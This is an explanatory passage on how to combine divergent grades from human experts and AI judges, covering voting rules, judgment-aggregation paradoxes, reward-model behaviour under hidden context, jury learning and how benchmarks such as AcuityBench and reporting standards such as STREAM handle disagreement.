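Other cases could be mistakes or a different standard. In about half of the 51 shared errors, the judges mostly called a pair of statements a contradiction when the correct label was something else, although only 16.5% of the pairs in the test were labeled contradictions. For example, "A woman is eating lunch in a park" and "A woman is eating in a restaurant" contradict each other if they describe the same woman at the same moment, but not if they may be about different women. Judges who always assume that it's the same woman are applying a rule consistently. Whether that rule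 is a mistake depends on what the person who wrote the task wanted.

Developers can investigate such cases by asking people for every answer they find reasonable (their response set). If most people would also accept the panel's answer, the panel hasn't made a mistake. Developers can also give the AI judges the competing rule and have them grade again. For the Thai answers, they would tell the models that leaving out the decisive statute makes the reasoning unusable. If the grades fell to A's level, the models could apply A's standard but had defaulted to another one. If the grades stayed near 6, adding that instruction wouldn't be enough to represent A's view on the panel.

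## What does each way of combining grades favour?

An editor or a training run usually needs a single result from several grades, and that result can depend on how the grades are combined. Suppose graders F and G each give report X a 7 and report Y a 6, while H gives X a 2 and Y a 6.

| Rule | Report X | Report Y | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.33 | 6 | Y |
| Median (the middle grade) | 7 | 6 | X |
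| Majority | Preferred by F and G | Preferred by H | X |
| Veto (any grade below 4 rejects a report) | Rejected | Kept | Y |

The rules give different results because they treat H's 2 differently. In the mean it counts in proportion to its size, in the median and the majority it is only one vote against X, and under the veto it decides the result by itself. The veto gives the right answer if H found an invented drug trial, and the median and the majority do if H misread a table, but none of the rules takes H's reason into account.

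### Mean, median, majority and veto

Averaging cancels independent errors, but a single extreme grade can move the mean a long way. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes how this happens with AI judges. If a judge's reply isn't in the required format, the software may record its scores as zeros. When three judges would all give a report a 7, one such zero lowers the mean to 4.67. One small judge gave wrongly formatted replies to 33% of the prompts in a multilingual benchmark, where the average across 13 judges was 3.4%.

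Acharya and colleagues replace the mean with the geometric median, which is the set of scores with the smallest total distance from the judges' sets of scores. It can tolerate wild scores from fewer than half the judges. When Acharya and colleagues deliberately corrupted some scores, the largest gains over the mean came from fake scores that could be far outside the grading scale, which a simple range check would catch. When the fake scores looked plausible for each quality separately, the gain was about 19%. The mean was still better for ordinary random errors. Their model, like Dawid and Skene's, assumes one correct answer, so it can't distinguish a judge with an unusual but defensible standard from a broken one.

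Graders can also move the mean on purpose. Suppose H really thinks X deserves a 5. Reporting a 5 would give X a mean of 6.33, and X would beat Y. By reporting a 2, H lowers the mean to 5.33, closer to H's real opinion, and Y wins. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) uses a similar example to show that averaging isn't strategyproof, meaning that a grader can bring the result closer to their own opinion by misreporting it. The median is strategyproof in this case, since it is 7 whether H reports a 5 or a 2.

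But the median can miss differences that most people would want to count. In *No Agreement Without Loss*, Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) compare a paper graded 8, 8, 3 and 8 with one graded 8, 8, 9 and 8. Both have a median of 8. They propose that a paper should get a higher result whenever its grades, put in order, are never lower than another paper's and at least one is higher. They then prove that a rule with this property can't be strategyproof if it also changes smoothly with the grades and leaves unanimous grades as they are. A developer who wants a low grade to count therefore has to accept that a grader could exaggerate one. That risk may be small with hired experts who don't care which report wins, but it's larger with reviewers judging their competitors.

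On a pass-or-fail question with an odd number of graders, the majority and the median give the same answer. When graders compare two reports, a majority vote gives F's and G's one-point preferences each the same weight as H's four-point preference. With three reports, a majority vote may not produce a winner. If three graders rank the reports XYZ, YZX and ZXY, most prefer X to Y, most prefer Y to Z, and most prefer Z to X.

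Majorities can also depend on one person. X beats Y by two votes to one, so replacing F with someone who thinks like H would reverse the result. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) claims that if even one item is decided by a single vote, rankings of AI systems based on majority votes can't be completely stable when the panel changes. That is too strong as stated, because a system that passes 90 of 100 tasks will stay ahead of one that passes 10, whichever way a single close vote goes. The paper's own proof sketch assumes that the systems' scores are close. As an alternative, the paper uses a model like Dawid and Skene's to give each item partial credit, so a report with an 11% chance of deserving a pass earns 0.11 instead of 0. Replacing one grader then changes the score gradually.

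A veto gives the most power to the strictest grader. Suppose each of three graders wrongly fails a sound report 5% of the time and notices an invented drug trial 40% of the time. If they work independently, a majority vote and a veto compare as follows.

| Report | Chance that a majority fails it | Chance that at least one grader vetoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.7% | 14% |
| Contains an invented trial | 35% | 78% |

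The veto catches more than twice as many invented trials and rejects about 20 times as many sound reports. That may be worthwhile when graders are checking medical advice for danger. Larger panels reject more sound reports, and a panel of ten would veto 40% of them. If graders hold different standards, the work they grade has to satisfy the strictest grader. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of 360 chatbot replies a 2 for boundaries, so a veto on grades below 4 would have rejected at least those 332, whatever grades A and B gave.

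It is easy to choose a veto by accident, because the same voting rule can be strict for one criterion and lenient for another. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software in which several AI judges vote on each criterion in a rubric, and the user can require a majority, a weighted majority, a unanimous vote or a single vote. If the criterion is "every citation exists", requiring unanimity lets any judge block the report. If the criterion is "the report invents a citation", requiring unanimity lets a single judge who misses the invented citation save the report.

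### Voting by criterion or by verdict

With a rubric, graders can vote on each criterion or on the final verdict. For example, if a report passes only when its methods are sound and its conclusions are supported, graders can vote on those two criteria separately or on whether the report passes.

| Grader | Sound methods? | Supported conclusions? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Yes | Yes | Pass |
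| G | Yes | No | Fail |
| H | No | Yes | Fail |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Fail |

The report passes if the panel votes on each criterion, since a majority finds that it meets each one, but fails by two votes to one if the panel votes on verdicts. This happens even though all the graders accept the same rubric and none has reasoned badly. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges, where a majority may find that there was a contract and a majority may find that the defendant broke it, yet a majority also finds that the defendant isn't liable.

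With three criteria, a report can pass by majority vote on each criterion even though every grader would fail it. This happens when each of three graders judges a different criterion unmet, so every criterion passes by two votes to one. The same problem arises with numerical scores. If the criteria have equal weights, each of these graders would give the report two thirds of the points, but a majority vote on each criterion gives it full marks. Averaging the graders' answers to each criterion, or their total scores, would give two thirds.

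List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that no voting rule can always avoid this kind of conflict if it meets three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** The rule accepts any combination of answers, provided each grader's own answers are complete and consistent.
- **Anonymity:** It doesn't matter which grader gave which answers.
- **Systematicity:** The panel's answer to each question depends only on the graders' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

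By the theorem, any rule that meets all three conditions will sometimes leave a question undecided, give contradictory answers or reject something that follows from its other answers. Majority voting on every question meets the conditions, and in the table most graders accept each criterion but most reject the verdict that follows from the two together.

A panel can avoid inconsistency by giving something up. Voting by criterion gives up systematicity, because the panel derives the verdict instead of voting on it. Voting on the verdict alone leaves the panel with no view on the criteria, so it can't tell the report's author what was wrong. Giving an editor the final say breaks anonymity. The panel could also require a majority of more than two thirds for any answer, which List and Pettit show guarantees consistency for two criteria and a verdict. With three graders that means unanimity, and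 F, G and H aren't unanimous on either criterion or the verdict.

The last way to avoid the paradox is to restrict how the graders can disagree. Majority voting gives consistent answers if an odd number of graders can be lined up so that, on every question, all the yeses are at one end. This is always possible if the graders differ only in strictness, since they can be ordered from most lenient to strictest. F, G and H can't be lined up this way because G is stricter about conclusions and H about methods. The paradox arises only when graders differ in what they are strict about, as expert graders often do.

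Knowing why the graders disagree helps in choosing between the two votes. Dietrich and List report in *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (2007) that voting by criterion is more likely to reach the correct verdict if each criterion has a true answer, each grader is more often right than wrong, and their errors are independent. This doesn't hold for every report. Suppose three graders are each right about each criterion 70% of the time.

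| Report | Passes by criterion | Passes by verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both criteria | 61% | 49% |
| Has sound methods but unsupported conclusions | 17% | 11% |

Voting by criterion does better on good reports, but also passes more bad ones. Its advantage on good reports grows with the size of the panel. A grader has to be right on both criteria to pass a good report, which happens only 49% of the time. A very large panel voting on verdicts would therefore probably fail the report, while the same panel voting by criterion would almost certainly pass it. But if G and H disagree because they mean different things by "sound" and "supported", there may be no true answers for the panel to find. Voting by criterion then passes a report that satisfies only F's standard.

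Voting by criterion also gives graders more reason to misreport. G wants the report to fail because its conclusions are unsupported. If G also claims that the methods are unsound, the methods lose by two votes to one and the report fails. Under a vote on verdicts, G can just vote to fail it. Dietrich and List find that the two procedures lead to the same results if graders care only about the verdict and each casts the vote that best serves that aim, given the others' votes. The procedures differ only if some graders care about getting the criteria right.

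### Learning how reviewers weigh criteria

Organisers can also replace voting with a formula that turns scores on criteria into a verdict. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence tried this in 2013. Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 6 on eight criteria and were supposed to recommend a strong accept for any paper with a 5 or 6 on at least one criterion and no 1 on any, though many ignored this rule. The organisers wanted exciting but imperfect papers. As Noothigattu and colleagues point out, a clearly written paper that is below average in every other way would also get a strong accept under this rule.

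Noothigattu and colleagues propose learning the formula from the reviews. They assume only that raising a paper's score on a criterion never lowers a reviewer's verdict. Among all formulas with this property, they look for the one that makes the following total as small as possible:

total distance = sum over all reviews of |reviewer's verdict − formula's verdict on the same criterion scores|

The formula's score then replaces the reviewer's own overall judgement, so a paper no longer does badly just because its reviewers happen to care unusually little about originality.

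They could have squared the distances or combined them in other ways, and no correct verdicts exist to show which way is best. So they test a family of formulas against three axioms. Consensus requires the formula to agree with unanimous reviewers, efficiency requires that a paper with better verdicts never does worse, and strategyproofness requires that no reviewer can gain by misreporting. Only the plain sum of distances satisfies all three. Some reasonable-looking alternatives fail badly. One squares each reviewer's distances, adds them and takes the root, then sums the results over reviewers. If one paper's verdicts are 2, 0 and 0 and another's are 0, 1 and 0, this formula scores the first paper 0.25 and the second 0.30, even though the first has better verdicts.

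When all reviewers judge all papers and agree on the criterion scores, the plain sum gives each paper the median of its reviewers' verdicts. If six reviewers think like D, who puts 70% of the weight on accuracy, and four think like E, who puts 60% on originality, the learned formula gives report X a 7.8 and report Y a 6.9. These are exactly the scores D would give, and E's standard has no effect. The method treats every paper alike, but only by applying the majority's standard to all of them.

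Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. Reviewers' verdicts differed from the formula's by an average of 0.47 points on a ten-point scale. The method would have kept 79.2% of the 649 accepted papers and replaced about 135. The researchers consider the new selection better because it represents the whole community's opinion, but the data don't show that the 135 replacements were better papers.

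Barceló and colleagues object that the proofs hold only if reviewers agree on the criterion scores. If one reviewer gives a paper a 9 for accuracy and another gives it a 6, the method is no longer strategyproof, and a reviewer can gain a lot from a tiny misreport. Such disagreement is normal, since experts often differ on criteria as well as weights. They also say that AAAI 2022 used the method more cautiously, to identify reviews whose verdicts fitted their criterion scores unusually badly. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) uses the average distance from the learned formula to measure how subjective evaluators are. Neither use shows whether a poor fit comes from an unusual standard or from carelessness.

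### How a reward model combines choices

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Graders choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict the choices by giving each answer a score, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers with high scores. The usual reward model assumes that

probability of preferring X to Y = e^(score of X) ÷ (e^(score of X) + e^(score of Y))

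The fitting procedure adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the graders' choices as closely as possible. If two thirds of graders prefer X to Y and there are no other reports, X's score exceeds Y's by ln 2, or about 0.69. The model treats the split as random variation around one shared set of preferences, so it gives the same scores whether every grader chooses X two thirds of the time or two thirds of graders always choose X and the rest always choose Y.

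Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what the model learns in the second case in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects graders' choices but isn't included in the reward model's input, such as who the grader is. They prove that if graders compare every pair equally often and there is unlimited data, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each other option.

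Suppose F, G and H also grade two weaker reports, Z and W, and each gives Z a 5 and W a 4. The table shows how often each report beats each of the others.

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Against W | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Y | 1/3 | | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Z | 1/3 | 0 | | 1 | 0.44 |
| W | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | | 0.11 |

The reward model ranks Y first, although most graders prefer X to every other report. Without Z and W, it would rank X first. It would also rank X first if Z and W were so bad that even H preferred X to them, because X's average would rise to 0.89 while Y's stayed at 0.78. Nobody's opinion of X or Y changes in either case. The model's ranking of two answers therefore depends partly on which other answers the developer included, which graders may not know and developers may never have considered.

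A single grader can exploit this. If F pretends that Y is the worst of the four reports, Y's average falls to 0.56 and X comes first.

Collecting more comparisons won't recover the graders' average opinion, because choices don't show how strongly people feel. If H gives X a 2 and Y a 6, the mean favours Y, but if H gives X a 5 instead, the mean favours X. H chooses Y over X in both cases, so the comparison data are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility (how much answers benefit people on average) from comparisons alone.

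Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Suppose 80% of its users are from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, while the other 20% need the information. If it is worth −1 to the first group and +10 to the second, its average value is +1.2. But four in five comparisons go against including it, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out. They also note that giving more influence to people with strong feelings can be dangerous.

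They also prove that, under mild conditions, the reward model does rank answers by their average utility if the hidden context only adds independent random errors with the same distribution for every answer. Standard training is therefore much easier to defend if expert graders share a standard and sometimes make mistakes than if they hold different standards.

The Borda count always ranks one answer above another if every grader prefers it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge and colleagues, 2024) shows that reward models can lack this property. When a model's score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the usual fitting method can produce a model that ranks one answer above another even though everyone prefers the second, because the same few weights have to fit all the comparisons at once.

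### Training on an average that no grader holds

Choosing the report with the highest average grade can do only limited damage, because the reports are already written. Training a model on average grades can do more damage, because the model learns to produce whatever raises the average, including answers that one group of graders likes much more and another likes less.

Suppose a developer trains a model on the average of D's and E's grades. At first its reports score 7 for both accuracy and originality, so D and E both give them a 7. During training, the model learns to raise originality to 10 by letting accuracy fall to 5.

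| | Accuracy | Originality | D's grade | E's grade | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| After training | 5 | 10 | 6.5 | 8 | 7.25 |

The average improves, but D's opinion of the reports gets worse. If it had been easier for the model to raise accuracy by giving up originality, E's opinion might have got worse instead. So which standard suffers depends partly on what is easy for the model to change, and neither grader chose that. A developer who tracks only the average would see steady progress in both cases.

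Chatbot experiments by Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that this can affect safety. Half the choices in their dataset came from people told to prefer helpful and honest answers, and half from people told to prefer harmless ones. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving the harmful answer. They also measured how often each model matched people's judgements about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

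| Choices used to fit the reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored the harmful answer higher about a quarter of the time, probably because enough helpfulness made up for the harm. People following the harmlessness instructions would presumably have rejected most of those answers. The groups differed because they had different instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how much differences in experts' own standards would distort a combined model. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the reward models. Doing so might have made the problem worse, since training would have pushed the chatbot towards answers that make up for harm with helpfulness.

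A rule closer to a veto did better. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, without data on which instructions lay behind each choice. Ranking answers by the middle of the range didn't help, and the two versions of the model scored the harmful answer higher 30.5% and 32.1% of the time. Ranking by the bottom 1% of the range cut these rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, while agreement about helpfulness stayed at about 66%. Under this rule, an answer needs a decent score even from the graders who like it least. But as with any veto, a few careless graders could also hold back good answers.

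## When should divergent grades be kept apart?

A mean, a majority vote or a reward model combines several grades into one, and whoever uses the result can't tell which standards went into it. Developers can instead choose one standard before grading starts, record the standard each grader holds, keep all the grades, or look again when graders disagree. Each option has drawbacks, and the best choice depends on what the grades are for.

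### Choosing one standard openly

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. In prescriptive annotation, the organisers write one view into detailed guidelines, and annotators apply it even when they disagree with it. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, and the organisers keep the answers as a kind of survey. A social media company needs prescriptive labels to train a model on its content policy, while a researcher who studies beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues object mainly to projects that never choose between the two, because the resulting labels are neither a survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one view.

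The difference was tested by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Question and instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

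Asking annotators to apply criteria did not raise agreement until the criteria were detailed. The group with the short definition probably filled the gaps with their own opinions, since they disagreed about much the same posts as the group who gave personal views. A developer who asks experts whether a reply "sets appropriate boundaries", with only a sentence of explanation, should expect similar disagreement. The posts were short, though, and detailed guidelines may not raise agreement as much for long research reports.

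When graders are given a prescriptive rule, disagreement means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, and the organisers can fix either. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them, which they can't do with an average. But good guidelines take a lot of work. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them in 2021, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

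Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would have helped their psychiatrists. They say that experts who talk until they agree may only be conforming, and that settling the dispute would require someone to abandon a clinical philosophy. This is a good objection to discussing cases until everyone gives the same grade, but a weaker one to a written rule, because people can apply a rule they don't believe in. A psychiatrist who thinks AI reminders are pointless can still check whether a reply contains one. If the form also has a box for "I would have graded this differently", the developer gets consistent grades and a record of the dissent.

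### Recording each grader's standard

Jafari and colleagues would prefer to have experts state their clinical framework before grading, then keep the grades sorted by framework. They haven't tested this, and there is reason to doubt that broad statements would help much. Their psychiatrists' outlooks didn't predict the harm grades well, and when Lin and colleagues gave a model the experts' descriptions of their criteria, it usually imitated the experts less accurately. A narrow question, such as whether a good reply has to mention that it comes from an AI, would probably work better. The developer can compare the answer with the grades, which is hard to do with a statement like "I value cultural context".

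Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed a way to use such records, originally for deciding whether online comments are toxic. It works as follows:

1. Collect labels and record who gave each one, along with any facts about the labellers that may matter, such as gender or political affiliation.
2. Train a model to predict how each labeller would label a new comment, much as a film recommender predicts each viewer's rating.
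3. Compose a jury by deciding how many seats go to which kinds of people.
4. Fill the seats at random with labellers who fit, predict their labels for the new comment, and average them. Repeat this with many juries.
5. Take the median of the juries' averages as the verdict.

Suppose a developer composes a jury of ten clinicians, and a chatbot's reply needs an average of 3 to pass. Six seats go to clinicians who are satisfied if the reply recommends professional help, and they would give it a 4. The other four go to clinicians who insist on an AI reminder, and they would give it a 2. The average is 3.2, so the reply passes. The developer can then ask for a counterfactual jury, meaning the smallest change of seats that would reverse the verdict. Giving one more seat to the stricter clinicians lowers the average to exactly 3, which still passes, but giving them two lowers it to 2.8. (In practice,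 clinicians in the same group would differ too, and the system shows how many of the sampled juries would have decided otherwise.)

Gordon and colleagues had 18 moderators of online communities compose juries. Non-White jurors had 2.9 times as much representation on these juries as in the original dataset, and this greater diversity changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. The study doesn't show that the changed classifications were better, and it's hard to see how it could, since the people involved disagree about what a better decision is.

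A jury still averages the grades, but the developer chooses the weights and other people can see them. To keep the standards fully apart, the developer can instead report each group's verdict or require a reply to pass with both groups.

Xu and Jurgens describe another method, NUTMEG, that resembles Dawid and Skene's but estimates a separate correct label for each group of annotators. This could help with graders like the three who were the only ones to look up citations, but only if the developer already knows they form a group and has recorded them as one. Their shared verdicts then count as the group's answer instead of as three people's errors. Xu and Jurgens also warn against assuming that people in a group think alike, since membership often doesn't predict how one person will label one item.

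### Keeping the whole spread of verdicts

A developer can also train a model on the share of graders who gave each verdict. Suppose three of five experts pass a report and two fail it, and the model predicts a pass with probability *p*. The usual measure of the model's error, called cross-entropy, is then

loss = −(0.6 × ln *p* + 0.4 × ln(1 − *p*))

The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when *p* is 0.6, and it rises to 1.85 if the model predicts 0.99. If the developer keeps only the majority's verdict, the loss is −ln *p*, which keeps falling as *p* approaches 1. Training on the majority's verdict therefore pushes the model towards predicting a certain pass for a report that divides experts.

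*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of physicians' verdicts to test AI models. It has 914 descriptions of medical problems, and the task is to choose how urgently the person needs care: monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department now. Emergency physicians rated 667 of the cases, with five physicians per case, and could choose two neighbouring levels if both seemed defensible. On 217 cases they disagreed so much that Linzmayer and colleagues kept the whole spread instead of a single answer. They then asked 12 models about each case five times and compared each model's answers with the physicians'.

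To match the spread of the physicians' answers, the 12 models' answers would have to move by an average of 0.82 to 0.96 levels, depending on the model, or nearly a full level of urgency. Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that no model closely matches the physicians and that the models' answers are generally less varied than the physicians'.

Chance probably explains part of this gap, because five answers are a small sample. If the profession were divided evenly between two neighbouring levels, two panels of five physicians would differ by about 0.25 levels on average. If opinion were spread evenly across all four levels, the panels would differ by about 0.66. A model that matched the profession perfectly would show a similar gap, so the models' real shortfall is probably smaller than the published figures.

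A chatbot's advice shouldn't vary the way experts' verdicts do. If 60% of physicians would tell a patient to stay at home and 40% would send them to hospital, a chatbot that accounts for the disagreement, and perhaps mentions it, would be more useful than one that picks an answer at random for each user. The spread of verdicts is therefore a better target for a model that predicts experts' grades than for one that gives advice.

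Measuring a representative spread also takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, according to Röttger and colleagues, who mention a study with 641 annotators that covered only 15 items. Gordon and colleagues point out that a developer who has to make a decision usually needs to know who disagrees and why, which the spread alone doesn't show.

### Treating a split as a warning

The easiest way to use a split between graders is to look at the item again. Jafari and colleagues recommend human review or more cautious behaviour by the AI system when disagreement is high. They also recommend measuring agreement on each quality separately. A developer might then average the grades for qualities on which experts agree well and review the splits on the others.

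This is simple for replies that experts have already graded. Once the chatbot is in use, no panel grades its replies, so the developer has to predict which ones experts would disagree about. Researchers who evaluate search engines have used such predictions to send documents likely to be contested for extra review. Kohli's models also predicted fairly well which pairs of sentences people would disagree about, but Borgohain and Mariathas's model did no better than chance at predicting when physicians would disagree. For medical chatbots, a rule based on the topic, such as reviewing conversations about suicide, may be more dependable for now.

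Reviewing a divided case doesn't necessarily settle it either. In *AcuityBench*, one physician reviewed 20 of the most divided cases and agreed with the panel's median in only six. A senior colleague may just add another opinion unless they have something the panel didn't, such as the patient's test results or the authority to choose a standard.

More cautious behaviour can also do harm. Jafari and colleagues point out that a chatbot that refers users elsewhere too quickly can cut off support for people with little access to professionals, while one that does so too slowly can fail people in a crisis.

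### Rewards, benchmarks and safety decisions

The choice among these methods depends on how much harm a wrong pass can do and whether the developer needs a single answer.

| Use of the grades | Cost of a wrong pass | Is one answer necessary? | How to handle different standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The model learns to repeat the fault | Each output needs a score, but it can come from several separate ones | Write a rule if possible, or else fit a reward model for each standard and track them all |
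| Published benchmark | Readers overrate a system until someone corrects the score | No | Publish a score for each standard |
| Safety decision | People may be hurt | Usually, because the developer has to release the system or hold it back | Investigate objections first, then apply a stated rule |

Benchmarks are the easiest place to keep standards apart, because readers can choose the score that matters to them. On the 527 cases in *AcuityBench* with a single clear answer, two older models chose the right level of urgency about equally often, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.3% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 78.0%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice was too urgent in 18.2% of cases and not urgent enough in 2.5%, while GPT-5-mini's was too urgent in 5.5% and not urgent enough in 16.5%. Someone worried about overcrowded emergency departments could reasonably prefer GPT-5-mini, while someone worried about missed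 heart attacks would prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To produce a training reward, the developer eventually has to combine the scores. But with a separate reward model for each standard, the developer can at least see when training improves the reports by one standard and makes them worse by another, and stop training.

### When one expert objects

Suppose a chatbot advises people with a certain kind of mild chest pain to see a doctor within a few weeks. Four of five emergency physicians give this advice a passing grade. The fifth fails it because she wants the chatbot to send these people to an emergency department immediately.

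We can compare the two policies by counting each unnecessary emergency visit as a loss of 1. The table gives the losses for 1,000 users, first as the four physicians see them and then under each of two reasons the fifth might have for disagreeing.

| View | Users who need emergency care | Cost of missing one | Total cost if nobody goes | Total cost if everybody goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four physicians | 5 | 100 | 500 | 995 |
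| The fifth, if she thinks the risk is higher | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 950 |
| The fifth, if she thinks a missed emergency is worse | 5 | 500 | 2,500 | 995 |

If the fifth physician thinks the risk is higher, the dispute is about a fact, and hospital records might settle it. Until someone checks, the developer has to allow for some probability *q* that she is right. The expected number of users who need emergency care is then 5 + 45*q*, and sending everybody is the better choice once *q* is above about 11%. So even a developer who is 85% sure that the majority is right should act on her objection, which a majority vote would ignore.

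Checking who is right before choosing a policy is better still. If the fifth physician has a 20% chance of being right, the expected loss per 1,000 users is equivalent to 1,400 unnecessary visits if nobody goes and 986 if everybody goes. If the developer checks first and then chooses the policy with the lower loss, the expected loss falls to 590. That reduction of almost 400 should easily justify some hours of expert time.

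Records can't settle the dispute if the fifth physician disagrees only because she thinks a missed emergency is five times as bad as her colleagues do. Someone has to decide how much a missed emergency should count. The majority's weight isn't necessarily right just because four of the five physicians share it.

This argument for heeding a lone dissenter depends on a missed emergency being far worse than a false alarm. If the fifth physician objected only to the chatbot's tone, and a needlessly stiff reply were about as bad as a needlessly casual one, the developer should change the tone only if the physician was more likely to be right than wrong.

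### Who should choose the standard?

All of these methods require someone to choose which standards count. The organisers do this when they write the guidelines or decide the make-up of the jury, and Röttger and colleagues warn that organisers can easily overlook minority views if the people who hold those views aren't involved.

A developer with something to sell could also choose lenient graders. Gordon and colleagues defend jury learning as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". A developer acting in bad faith could use the search for a counterfactual jury to find exactly which seats to change to get a pass. Ordinary panels can be abused in the same way. Suppose 20% of experts would fail a report. A panel of five picked at random will pass it unanimously 33% of the time, so a developer who tries three panels and reports only the best result has a 70% chance of a unanimous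 pass. To prevent this, the developer can publish the composition of the panel before anyone grades, or let an outside body choose the graders.

Members of the public arguably have a claim to choose some standards. Emergency physicians know best how often mild chest pain turns out to be serious, but their training doesn't teach them how many unnecessary visits are worth one early diagnosis, and patients bear most of the consequences. Jafari and colleagues make a similar point about mental health, where patients, caregivers and community health workers may have their own views of what a chatbot should do. People may also accept a decision more readily if they helped make it. Gordon and colleagues cite research in which users saw decisions as more legitimate when juries of the platform's own members made them.

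The main difficulty is that the public disagrees too. Jafari and colleagues expect that consulting more kinds of people would increase the disagreement, and a public vote on every reply would bring back all the problems of majority voting. It seems more practical to consult the public about general rules, such as how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, and leave experts to estimate the risks and apply the rules. A public rule can still be unfair to a minority, but at least everyone affected can read and challenge it.

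### Small groups and scarce experts

The more standards a developer keeps apart, the fewer grades there are for each. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey, cites an earlier review's conclusion that learning from disagreement takes large datasets with many high-quality judgments per item. Expert panels rarely produce such datasets. If only one psychiatrist on a panel insists on AI reminders, a simulated jury with four seats for such psychiatrists has to fill all four with the same person.

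A common remedy for small groups is partial pooling, in which the model estimates a group's grades partly from everyone else's. Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful methods do this. Pooling reduces random error, but it can also bring back the averaging the developer wanted to avoid. If three strict graders average 2, everyone else averages 4, and the model weights the two averages equally, it estimates 3 for the strict group. Some developers instead ask AI models to stand in for missing graders, but Xu and Jurgens report that the results depend heavily on the prompt and may reproduce stereotypes. When there are only a few dissenters, keeping their written reasons is probably better than modeling their grades.

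Reviewing every split would take too much expert time. Physicians split on about 6,640 of HealthBench's cases, and having two physicians discuss each for 15 minutes would take more than 3,300 hours of physician time. Developers therefore have to start with the splits where wrongly passing a response could hurt someone. AI may be able to shorten the reviews. GPT-5.4 described what the disagreement was about in the 20 divided *AcuityBench* cases, and the reviewing physician rated every description at least 4 out of 5. But the same physician agreed with GPT-5.4's own verdict in only half of the cases, so its descriptions were more useful than its verdicts.

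### Reporting disagreement

However a developer handles divergent grades, other people can judge the result only if they know that the graders disagreed. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. If experts grade the model's answers, the developer must state whether agreement was high. For full credit, the developer must also give a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, or explain why none is suitable, and mention any disagreement with important implications for the assessment. Other criteria cover the number of graders per item, how the developer resolved their disagreements, and any notable disputes over what the results mean. McCaslin and colleagues warn that majority voting could suppress legitimate dissent and that a single decision-maker could have too much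 influence.

These rules would be an improvement, since Jafari and colleagues say that major papers on training with human feedback rarely report agreement. But a developer can meet the minimum with one vague sentence. STREAM also covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can get full credit for openly reporting very low agreement.

A developer can report its grading procedure clearly and still hide disagreement between graders. In an invented example from STREAM's model answers, three graders discuss every question on which their scores differ, and the developer excludes the 7% of answers on which they can't agree. But in a test for dangerous knowledge, an answer that one expert considers a workable weapons protocol and another considers useless may be the most important in the set. The developer should list such answers separately. If they are too dangerous to publish, it should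 show them to an independent body instead, as STREAM allows for sensitive details.

A good report would also include the standard the graders applied and who chose it. For the chest pain advice, it would include the failing grade from one of the five physicians, her reason for it, the result of any check, and who decided how much a missed emergency should count.
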